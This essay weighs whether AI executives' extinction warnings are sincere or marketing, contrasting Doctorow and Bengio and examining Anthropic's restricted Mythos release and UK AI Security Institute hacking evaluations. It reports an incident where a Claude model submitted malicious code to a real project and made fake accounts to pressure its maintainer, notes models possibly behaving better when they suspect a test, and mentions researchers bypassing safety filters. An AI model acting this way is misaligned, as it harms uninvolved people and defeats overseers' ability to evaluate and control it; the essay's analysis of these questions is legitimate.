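Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was among those who urged the world to concentrate on present problems. Meta was using AI to sell advertising and giving its models away, and rules about catastrophic risk might have stopped it from releasing them. So the argument that extinction is a distraction has been useful to a technology company too. By the reasoning critics apply to Altman, we should discount that argument when Clegg makes it, though not when Bender does.

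### Who was worried first

The fear of losing control to machines is much older than the AI companies, and the thinkers who developed it weren't selling chatbots. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could improve its own intelligence might quickly leave people behind. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources and to protect itself, because it couldn't achieve the goal if somebody switched it off. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made these ideas famous, came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

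This rules out the idea that the AI industry invented the danger to promote its products. It doesn't explain why executives repeat the warning now, because a company can easily use a sincere old argument commercially. For that we need to know what executives say when they aren't addressing customers, and a little of this became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a May 2015 email, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He seems to have been both worried and ambitious, so he is hard to fit into Doctorow's categories.

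Companies that wanted to advertise danger would presumably let their staff talk about it. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the US financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep them from reporting safety risks to the authorities. Swoboda and colleagues think this shows a company trying to limit discussion of every kind of harm. Doctorow could reply that a vague danger in the distant future makes better publicity than a specific fault in this year's product, so OpenAI would want to promote the first and hide the second. That is plausible, but it would mean that only the vaguest warnings are useful as publicity.

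Meta is harder for Doctorow to explain. It had as much reason as its rivals to make its AI look powerful, but its leaders didn't sign the statement. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had argued for years that the fears were misplaced. Leaders of the companies whose founders had long worried about AI did sign, so the signatures seem to follow people's beliefs at least as closely as their commercial interests. Meta's interest in releasing its models freely would also explain its absence.

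Price (2024), a philosopher, recalls in *Big bang, low bar* how managers overruled engineers who warned in 1986 that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He adds that an organization should ignore attacks on the motives of those who warn it unless the attacks affect the credibility of the advice. Attacks on the company heads' motives do affect it, since Altman's warning is weaker evidence than it would be if he had nothing to gain. But critics of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings have to address the danger itself, which was the subject of Doctorow's debate with Bengio.

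Ordinary listeners may not draw that distinction. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) believes that safety researchers mean what they say, and blames their manner for how few other people agree. One researcher, who leads safety work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, in a tone Wennerberg compares to announcing that the staff like a card game. By contrast, nobody doubts the sincerity of the protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

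## Doctorow's debate with Yoshua Bengio on whether the danger is real

Doctorow and Bengio argued about the danger itself on April 10, 2026, at a McGill Institute for the Study of Canada event in Montreal attended by several hundred people. Nahlah Ayed of the Canadian broadcaster CBC moderated, and her program *Ideas* aired the conversation on April 21 as *Will AI save us or damn us?* (2026). The third guest was the filmmaker and activist Astra Taylor. In *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026), Doctorow later praised the book she and Naomi Klein wrote about Silicon Valley's apocalyptic beliefs.

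Doctorow gave his side of the argument the following week in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. He reports that Bengio expects AI to become much more powerful. Bengio thinks that unless somebody builds a version that serves the public, people will face so much manipulation and surveillance that civilization will be at risk. He said several times that this possibility alone makes it irresponsible not to take precautions.

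Doctorow also calls Bengio "very certain" that AI is about to become superhuman, but Bengio wrote in his 2024 essay on the arguments against AI safety that progress could continue at the same rate or stall for decades. He and most other AI researchers had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to take decades, and he concludes that everyone should be humble about what comes next. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast that an AI learns from experience like a baby tiger, and that nobody knows whether the adult will be friendly or dangerous.

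Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. According to Doctorow, it aims to create an international consortium that builds AI as a "digital public good" which outsiders can inspect. Its main technical idea is what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. When another AI proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it would cause harm, and the operators could block the action if the estimate was too high.

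### Horses and blacksmiths

Doctorow's main reason for not worrying predates ChatGPT. In *Full Employment* (2020), a column for the science-fiction magazine *Locus*, he wrote that he could no more see a path from better machine learning to general AI than from better horse-breeding to an internal combustion engine. He later replaced the engine with a locomotive in his Washington speech. He linked to the column after the Montreal panel.

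He explained the comparison a few months later in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (2020). Machine learning finds correlations, for example that someone who types "hey" usually types "darling" next. It has no theory of why two things go together, so it can't detect its own mistakes. A doorbell camera has learned which shapes accompany a face, but it has no concept of a face, so it sometimes detects one in melting snow and warns the owner about a stranger. Doctorow thinks better statistics can approximate comprehension but never produce it.

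The same essay contains a better analogy than the horse. People understood pistons long before anyone built an internal combustion engine, but blacksmiths couldn't hammer metal precisely enough to make good ones. The best smith might have made a few that worked and thrown away many that didn't fit. An engine built with them would still have been unreliable, and the only way to improve it was to cast and machine the parts instead of hammering them. This analogy allows for partial success and places the limit at reliability, which we can measure.

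But a method that usually fails can still be extremely useful if its results can be checked, just as a smith who throws away nine pistons out of ten can still build a good engine if he can measure them accurately. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It published solutions or progress on 372 of them (about 9 percent), then withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Nearly half of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check step by step.

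Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, told PBS that the systems are clearly getting stronger because people have added loops that make them repeat a task until they get it right. This partly supports Doctorow, who had argued that predicting words from large amounts of text was not enough. But he had also said that reliability would require abandoning that method altogether, and the companies kept it and built new parts around it.

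### Mathematics without mathematicians

On November 3, Doctorow took up the mathematical results in *Separable* (2026). He starts with Thomas Edison, who toured the United States from 1915 to 1925 with a phonograph hidden behind a curtain. Audiences mistook its scratchy recordings for live musicians, because until then music had always come with a musician. Doctorow thinks chatbots fooled people for the same reason. People had never seen writing without a writer, so they imagined one, but, he writes, "No one is home inside the AI." With practice, many people learned to spot the difference.

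He wrote this before the year's two most famous proofs. Later in November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both come in versions for the proof checker Lean.

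The second result concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid they differ by one sign:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=ad-bc,\qquad \operatorname{perm}\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=ad+bc.$$

For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has more than two quintillion terms, but a well-known shortcut gives the determinant after a few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. A proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those that nobody has thought of. The AI can't have copied the answer from its training text, because no human had found it.

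Doctorow can still say that AI has no mind. Within a week of the Riemann news, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström something similar, that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis (*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, 2026). That may be true, and asking good questions is a large part of mathematics. But a system that only solves problems set by others could still be dangerous, depending on who sets them.

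Edison's audiences learned to hear the needle hiss, but a valid proof stays valid however practiced its readers become. Doctorow also concedes more in his essay's title than he seems to intend. If mathematics can be separated from mathematicians, then ability can be separated from a mind, as Bengio had argued two years earlier. Bengio thinks that consciousness is poorly understood and may not matter to whether AI is dangerous. He asks what an AI can do and what goals it pursues. In his view, saying that it "just predicts the next word" describes how it works rather than what it can do, and a chess program can beat its opponent whether or not it enjoys the game.

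Proofs are a special case, however, because a computer can check them, which it can't do for something like a foreign policy. The recent progress is therefore better evidence about tasks where success is easy to recognize, which unfortunately include breaking into computers, than about everything a human expert does.

### What a model did with an internet connection

Bengio also explains how an AI could do harm without malice. Suppose a company gives an AI a goal and a list of things it mustn't do. Nothing goes wrong if the goal is easy to reach within the rules, but if it is hard, the AI will search for an interpretation of the rules that lets it succeed, as a team of tax lawyers would. The company can't close every loophole in advance, because it wrote the rules in ordinary language and directly programs only how the AI learns.

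Bengio was mostly describing future systems, but by 2026 there was some evidence from existing ones. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions online during a safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

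Researchers then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. This weakens the hope that an AI will behave well once it knows enough about right and wrong. It also fits badly with Doctorow's picture of a danger that begins only when the machine becomes conscious, because a word predictor that nobody thinks is conscious tried to deceive a stranger.

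The incident has limits as evidence. The institute gave the model an internet connection and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would have met more obstacles. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, and some of the improvement may come from treating the situation as a test. Above all, creating a few fake accounts is far less serious than causing human extinction. The test showed that a model can pursue a task by means its operators didn't authorize. How much damage this could do depends on what the model can do and what people connect it to.

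Doctorow himself has described a far more dangerous connection. When the interviewer in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) brought up drones that kill without human input, Doctorow answered that he grew up in the 1980s fearing that an automatic system would mistake a flock of birds for missiles and launch a nuclear war. He accepts that an error-prone AI could kill many people if someone put it in charge of weapons and ran it too fast for anyone to review its decisions. He thinks the real problem is the nuclear weapons, and he wants war crimes trials rather than a moratorium on AI. But in the nuclear scenario, software that understands nothing could kill everybody, so he already accepts that a machine doesn't need a mind to be an existential risk, at least when it controls the missiles.

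### Pascal's wager

While Bengio was speaking in Montreal, Doctorow thought of Pascal's wager, although he didn't mention it on stage. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should try to believe in God. If God exists, the believer gains an eternity in heaven. If not, the believer has given up only some earthly pleasures. Let $p$ be the probability that God exists and $c$ the cost of a pious life. The expected gain from believing is

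$$p\cdot\infty - c=\infty\quad\text{for every } p>0.$$

The weakness of the wager is therefore that it works equally well for every $p$, however unlikely God is, so it gives no basis for deciding which $p$ to take seriously. The same calculation also supports any other religion that promises infinite bliss, including religions that forbid one another.

The calculation changes when the loss is finite. Suppose that AI will kill $L$ people with probability $p$, and that a precaution removes a fraction $r$ of that risk. The precaution then saves $r\,p\,L$ lives on average. If $L$ is eight billion, $r$ is a tenth and $p$ is 1 percent, that is eight million lives, which would justify a great deal of expense. If $p$ is one in a trillion, it is less than a thousandth of one life, so we can ignore the risk without needing a philosophical argument for dismissing tiny probabilities.

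Tiny probabilities become important again only if $L$ is enormous, as it is for some longtermists, who give great weight to people in the distant future. Doctorow mocks them in the Salon interview for caring about 10<sup>53</sup> artificial humans who may never exist. At that size, even a one-in-a-trillion risk outweighs everything that could happen to people alive today. His comparison with Pascal works well against this argument, but Bengio doesn't need the argument, because eight billion people are enough for his.

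Bengio had already answered the comparison in 2024, by pointing to a survey in which the median AI researcher gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing harm on the scale of extinction. The survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), covers 2,778 researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more. People don't usually treat probabilities of this size as a Pascal's wager. In February 2025, for example, astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4, large enough to destroy a city, a 3.1 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Space agencies pointed their telescopes at it, and within days the new observations had almost ruled out a collision.

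Unlike astronomers, who can calculate an orbit, the AI researchers were guessing. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Bengio admits that nobody has a model of AI risk comparable to a climate model, and he wouldn't base policy on the survey alone. But even if the typical researcher overestimated the risk by a factor of 100, and it is really one in 2,000, the same precaution would save 400,000 lives on average.

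The comparison with Pascal's wager applies only if the danger is so improbable that nothing short of an infinite stake could make it matter. Doctorow gives no figure for that probability. He relies on the horse and the locomotive to argue that the danger is practically impossible, so the comparison depends on that argument and adds nothing to it.

A different objection to Pascal would serve Doctorow better. Someone who worships the wrong god may anger the right one, and a precaution against AI may similarly increase the danger, so $r$ in the formula can be negative. For example, Musk backed OpenAI out of fear, and OpenAI then released the chatbot that set off the present race. LawZero faces this problem too, since a good method for predicting the consequences of an action could also help someone who wants to cause them. This is a reason to choose precautions carefully even if Bengio is right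 about the risk.

### "How do you know when you've lost?"

Doctorow's own objection to the AI version of the wager is that it never ends. In his post about the panel, he says humanity has already burned $1.4 trillion trying to summon a god from a word-guessing program, and no god has appeared. Sam Altman wants another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Musk talks of taking the planets apart to surround the sun with solar collectors. Doctorow asks why, if that fails too, we shouldn't try two suns, or two thousand.

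Anyone who tells investors that the next trillion dollars will bring superintelligence should also say what result would change their mind. The money already spent paid for the systems that wrote the proofs, but proving a famous theorem isn't a return on investment.

The question doesn't apply to Bengio, who isn't asking anyone to spend trillions on building a superintelligence. He would rather it were built later or not at all, unless someone learns to control it. LawZero, his nonprofit, began with about one dollar for every $47,000 in Doctorow's total. Bengio's work is a precaution, so it wouldn't be a failed bet if the danger never came. If the companies gave up tomorrow, their investors would be ruined, while he would have spent a few years on a problem that went away.

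Doctorow's figures could even support Bengio. In June, Doctorow told Salon that the bubble had doubled in a year from $700 billion. If these companies have any real chance of succeeding, the speed of their spending is a reason to hurry with the precautions.

But people can overspend on insurance, and a warning that no evidence could overturn would deserve Doctorow's mockery. Bengio says those who tell him not to worry can't provide a method that reliably controls even today's systems, so a method that passed hard tests on increasingly capable models would answer him. If companies spent more for several years and their models got no better, that would also be a reason to lower the estimate. The astronomers could drop their warning because they knew in advance which observations would settle the matter. Safety advocates would be more convincing if they also said what evidence would change their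 estimates, and put numbers on it.

### Corporations as artificial life

Doctorow is frightened of limited liability corporations, which he describes in terms that sound very much like Bengio's rogue AI. He says they are artificial life forms that have escaped our control, corrupted our knowledge and taken over our legislatures and courts.

In *Machina economicus*, Doctorow credits the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross with calling a corporation a "slow AI". The argument starts from *homo economicus*, the perfectly selfish person of economic models. Almost nobody behaves like that, but Doctorow thinks corporations do. He imagines an executive who believes in putting shareholders first. If killing a worker would cost the company $1,000,000 in fines and save it $1,000,000.01, the executive concludes that the worker has to die. Ted Chiang, whom Doctorow also cites, suggests that when Musk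 says he is terrified of AI, he is really afraid of the corporation he nominally runs.

As this parable illustrates, a corporation can pursue a goal for centuries even if none of its employees would choose it. Bengio uses the same comparison to explain why rules won't constrain an AI, noting that legislators keep patching laws after corporations find the loopholes.

Doctorow can't easily hold this view and also dismiss the danger from AI because it has no mind, since corporations such as Exxon don't have minds either. In *Rights for robots*, from the week after the panel, he insists that corporations aren't persons and that describing them as moral or immoral is a dead end. He adds that a chatbot is "more like a corporation than it is like a watershed", meaning that it deserves no empathy. If a corporation can threaten the human race without having a mind, software isn't safe just because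 it lacks one. He would have to argue instead that AI will never be capable enough to be dangerous, and the evidence of 2026 is against him.

The comparison also shows why AI might be harder to control than a corporation. In *Machina economicus*, Doctorow argues that four restraints made internet companies treat their users better in the past. Customers could leave for a competitor, regulators could punish the company, other programmers could write add-ons that undid its worst decisions, and its irreplaceable engineers could resign. The last restraint exists because a corporation is made of people, who leak documents, go on strike and occasionally refuse to do something awful. A company staffed mostly by software would lose that restraint, and it would act much faster than the slow AIs Doctorow has in mind.

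### Losing control without a takeover

Some AI safety researchers worry about almost exactly this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their society without any machine rebelling. Institutions look after people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. Whenever AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for a job, someone has an ordinary reason to use it, and the institution then needs people a little less.

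The changes reinforce one another. When companies make their money from AI, they lobby for laws that suit them. A government that collects most of its revenue from those companies has less to fear from a general strike. AI also produces more and more of the news and entertainment that influence what voters want. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, because a company that refused would lose business to one that didn't. After enough steps, people may no longer have the means to reverse them.

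Two other works on the subject resemble Doctorow's own writing. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) warns that AI will improve whatever we can measure at the expense of what we want, for example by reducing reported crime instead of actual crime. Doctorow complained in 2020 that police find more crime in Black neighborhoods because they stop more people there, and that software trained on the arrests will repeat the pattern. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future government funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens. Norway is a good counterexample, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

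Reverse centaurs fit this account, since they are people who lose authority over their work because an employer finds it profitable. Doctorow would probably like the politics, but he would dispute the premise that AI can do the jobs. He describes a crash in which the chatbots disappear and society has to rebuild its lost skills, while Kulveit and colleagues describe machines that keep working, so nobody needs those skills again.

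The theory is still mostly speculation, because nobody has yet observed a state going through the whole process and the evidence consists of comparisons like the one with oil. People can vote even if nobody needs their labor, and a parliament could tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such power lasts only as long as those in charge have a reason to respect it.

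### Doctorow's offer

At the end of his post, Doctorow proposes a deal. Bengio wants international digital public goods to protect people from a future AI, and Doctorow wants them now, to protect people from American technology companies. He means free, open and inspectable software for every device. Without it, he says, Donald Trump could order John Deere to switch off another country's tractors, or cut Denmark off from Office 365, iOS and Android. Doctorow proposes that they build his version first. If that breaks the power of the corporations, he says, perhaps nobody will be left with enough money to build the AI Bengio fears. If the threat remains, Doctorow will help Bengio fight it with the same programmers.

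Doctorow calls every moment of dependence on this technology a moment of "existential risk". Losing phones and office software would be a disaster for Denmark, but Danes would survive it. The offer is still sensible, because governments that could inspect and repair their own software would be safer whether the attacker was a president, a criminal or an AI. Weaker technology companies would also have less money for a race to superintelligence.

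Its flaw is the order of the two jobs. Doctorow has campaigned for an open internet for about 25 years, and the companies have grown larger in that time. Bengio thinks that AI as capable as human experts could be only a few years away, and that laws and treaties may take longer. Someone who believes this can't wait for Doctorow to defeat the limited liability corporation first. The two men would have to work on both problems at once, and Doctorow's reasons for wanting public infrastructure don't rule that out.

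They would then have to agree on what "open" means. Doctorow likes AI models that anyone can download, and he hopes they will outlast the bubble. Bengio thinks such releases have probably done more good than harm so far, but he points out that nobody can recall a model once it is public, or repair a flaw in every copy. He compares a sufficiently dangerous model to the DNA sequence of a deadly virus. He finds the question painful because he values open science. Still, he wants elected governments to decide which models can be released, while Doctorow's offer gives nobody the power to block a release.

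## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI warned that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so it published only a version about one-twelfth the size.

Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and keeping other scientists from reproducing the work. The feared harms didn't appear that year. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and two graduate students at Brown University replicated the full model using about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". AI-written spam and junk news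 sites did become common after ChatGPT, so OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but several years early, though it had described the delay as an experiment, partly to prepare for more capable models.

GPT-2 wasn't for sale, so OpenAI lost no revenue by holding it back. The company got worldwide publicity, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July, though nobody has shown that the publicity led to the investment. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, faced a similar choice seven years later as the head of Anthropic, but with a model that customers would have paid for immediately.

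### Two months between the warning and the sale

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and ruled out a general release. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

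Anthropic gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so they could repair flaws before criminals found them. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined at the start, and more than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

On June 9, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organizations could use, but adds filters. When a filter detects a request about hacking, for example, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

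Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. The quick change looks suspicious, but Anthropic blocked the public version's hacking skills, whereas OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 unchanged. A company can sincerely believe a model is dangerous without filters and safe enough with them.

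The US government doubted Fable's filters after researchers at Amazon found a way around them. On June 12 it barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws Fable had found in the Amazon test. It also added a filter against the researchers' technique. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

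### Who called it marketing

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman had himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and OpenAI had held back GPT-2. By May 7, OpenAI was also restricting a new hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI either shared Anthropic's worry, had noticed that the marketing worked, or both.

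Critics with less to gain also questioned the announcement. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who thought it "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't test the model and Anthropic hadn't made clear how much people had helped it. Marcus adds that AI can do harm without being generally intelligent. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complains that the 244-page technical document never gives a count for the "thousands" of flaws claimed in the announcement. Even Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, which discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, acknowledges that such warnings can come across as a strange kind of hype.

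Bruce Schneier, the security expert who had disagreed with Doctorow about Facebook, took a more mixed view. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the restricted release was much like the responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged. By June he was calling it "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) blamed journalists for repeating the company's claims uncritically and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

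Doctorow published his post about the Montreal debate nine days after the announcement, but it doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic. In it, he calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". That criticism doesn't quite apply to Anthropic's warning about Mythos, because a program can break into a computer without being intelligent in his sense. Journalists who repeated Anthropic's warning were spreading criti-hype, as Vinsel defined it, only if its claims were inflated.

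### Breaking into practice networks

Those claims are much easier to check than a warning of extinction, because testers can put a model on a practice network and count how often it takes it over. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated company network for this purpose. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results of AISI's later tests of a newer version. The table shows the number of complete takeovers in ten attempts at that network and at a second one.

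| Model | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the first network, a gap this large in Mythos's favor would still appear nearly one time in five. The results on the second network make a real difference more likely. Both networks were also easy targets, because the model started with access, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but couldn't say how Mythos would do against well-defended ones.

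Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected about 15 tests of hacking ability, which mostly measure how well a model can build a working attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates from these tests that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have been due around November. One of Anthropic's own results also suggests a jump in ability. Mythos turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for the company's previous best model.

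Epoch AI also explains why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos. They were comparing it with the early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and they often used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

But Anthropic probably overestimated its lead. It had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend, so OpenAI was only three or four months of ordinary progress behind. An exaggerated lead makes a seller look good, but it also misled defenders about how much time they had.

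### Finding flaws and fixing them

The evidence that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws is weaker. Records of serious flaws at 21 large organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, the $100 million in free use led far more people to search for flaws with AI, and they might have found many of the same ones with an older model. A security start-up reported that even small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

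The best comparison comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because its maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos reported five flaws, of which only one was a real vulnerability, and it was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws better than earlier tools. Mythos did better at Mozilla. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) notes that Mozilla used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and has fixed them. Epoch AI calls the overall gain in finding flaws unclear, which supports neither Anthropic's claim of a leap nor Schneier's flat denial of one. It thinks Mythos may help mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

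Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported in open-source software remain unfixed. By May 22, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, according to a company count recorded on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By November 2, according to Anthropic, they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12 percent. About five months into the project, VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, examined the totals in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity found 26,153 possible flaws, only about a tenth of which appeared in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two.

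Garrity also doubted the company's claim that about 91 percent of its findings were genuine, because the company had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. But withdrawn and duplicate findings made up only 9 percent of the ledger, which is roughly consistent with the claim. That share could still rise, since most of the other findings were waiting for a fix or a verdict.

The exaggeration is clearest in the severity ratings. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3 percent high or critical. In May, Anthropic announced that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. If the same gap applied to all of them, maintainers would put about 5,600 in those categories, which would still be alarming.

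The low repair rate is consistent with the warning, because attackers can still exploit unfixed flaws. Open-source maintainers, like programmers who review AI-written code, receive work from a machine faster than they can check it. Anthropic also has to check its findings before reporting them, and says this is what slows it down. In at least 18 cases, someone patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

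The whole software industry now has this problem. Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, according to Schneier. Google and other companies have also published record numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about 100 other organizations warned in an open letter that the time for patching flaws was running short.

These figures count repairs, not attacks, so they don't show whether criminals are breaking into more systems. Nor can we tell what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April, because it didn't. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had helped to publicize the danger, later put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, in Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

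### What the warning cost and what it earned

Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model. It probably lost less revenue than that suggests, because it was short of computing power. Even when it launched Fable in June, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity. The $100 million in free use was less than 1 percent of the company's second-quarter revenue, and providing it must have cost less than the list price.

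The safeguards also annoy paying customers when their filters block harmless requests. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to catch people trying to get around the filters. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this change "carries real costs for us with customers".

Then the government took both models off the market for more than two weeks. Doctorow assumes that rules against catastrophe cost AI companies nothing. This order concerned hacking rather than extinction, but it shows that a government can stop a company from selling a product it considers dangerous. Meanwhile, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6 percent on one hacking test, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no explanation for the difference in treatment.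 Anthropic may have drawn officials' attention with its own warning. Politics may also have played a part, since Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon by refusing to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, thought the order wouldn't help because the danger came from the general rise in AI's abilities rather than from one model.

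Against these costs, Anthropic got enormous publicity and a reason for some of the world's largest companies to work closely with it. Once their free use ran out, partners were also to pay for the restricted model, at two and a half times the price Anthropic later set for Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which included both the restricted release and most of the shutdown. Most customers were paying for other models during those months, so the growth doesn't prove that the warning attracted them, but the warning didn't do the business much harm.

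A warning about hacking is also a much better advertisement than one about extinction, because it describes something customers need. A bank that believes Mythos can break into its systems will want to use Mythos to find the holes before criminals get a similar model. The better the model is at hacking, the more accurate the warning and the stronger the bank's reason to buy. Anthropic could therefore profit from a warning that was broadly true, though the company overstated its lead over OpenAI and the severity of many of the flaws. It also hadn't shown that Mythos was much better than older models at finding them.

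## The AI chiefs' call for a slowdown in September 2026

When Anthropic warned that Mythos could break into computers, it was describing a product it would soon sell. Later in 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a limit on how fast they could improve their own models, which looks much harder to profit from.

In July, before their chiefs called for a slowdown, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter to the US government. They asked for help in developing the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies may build AI above a given level of ability.

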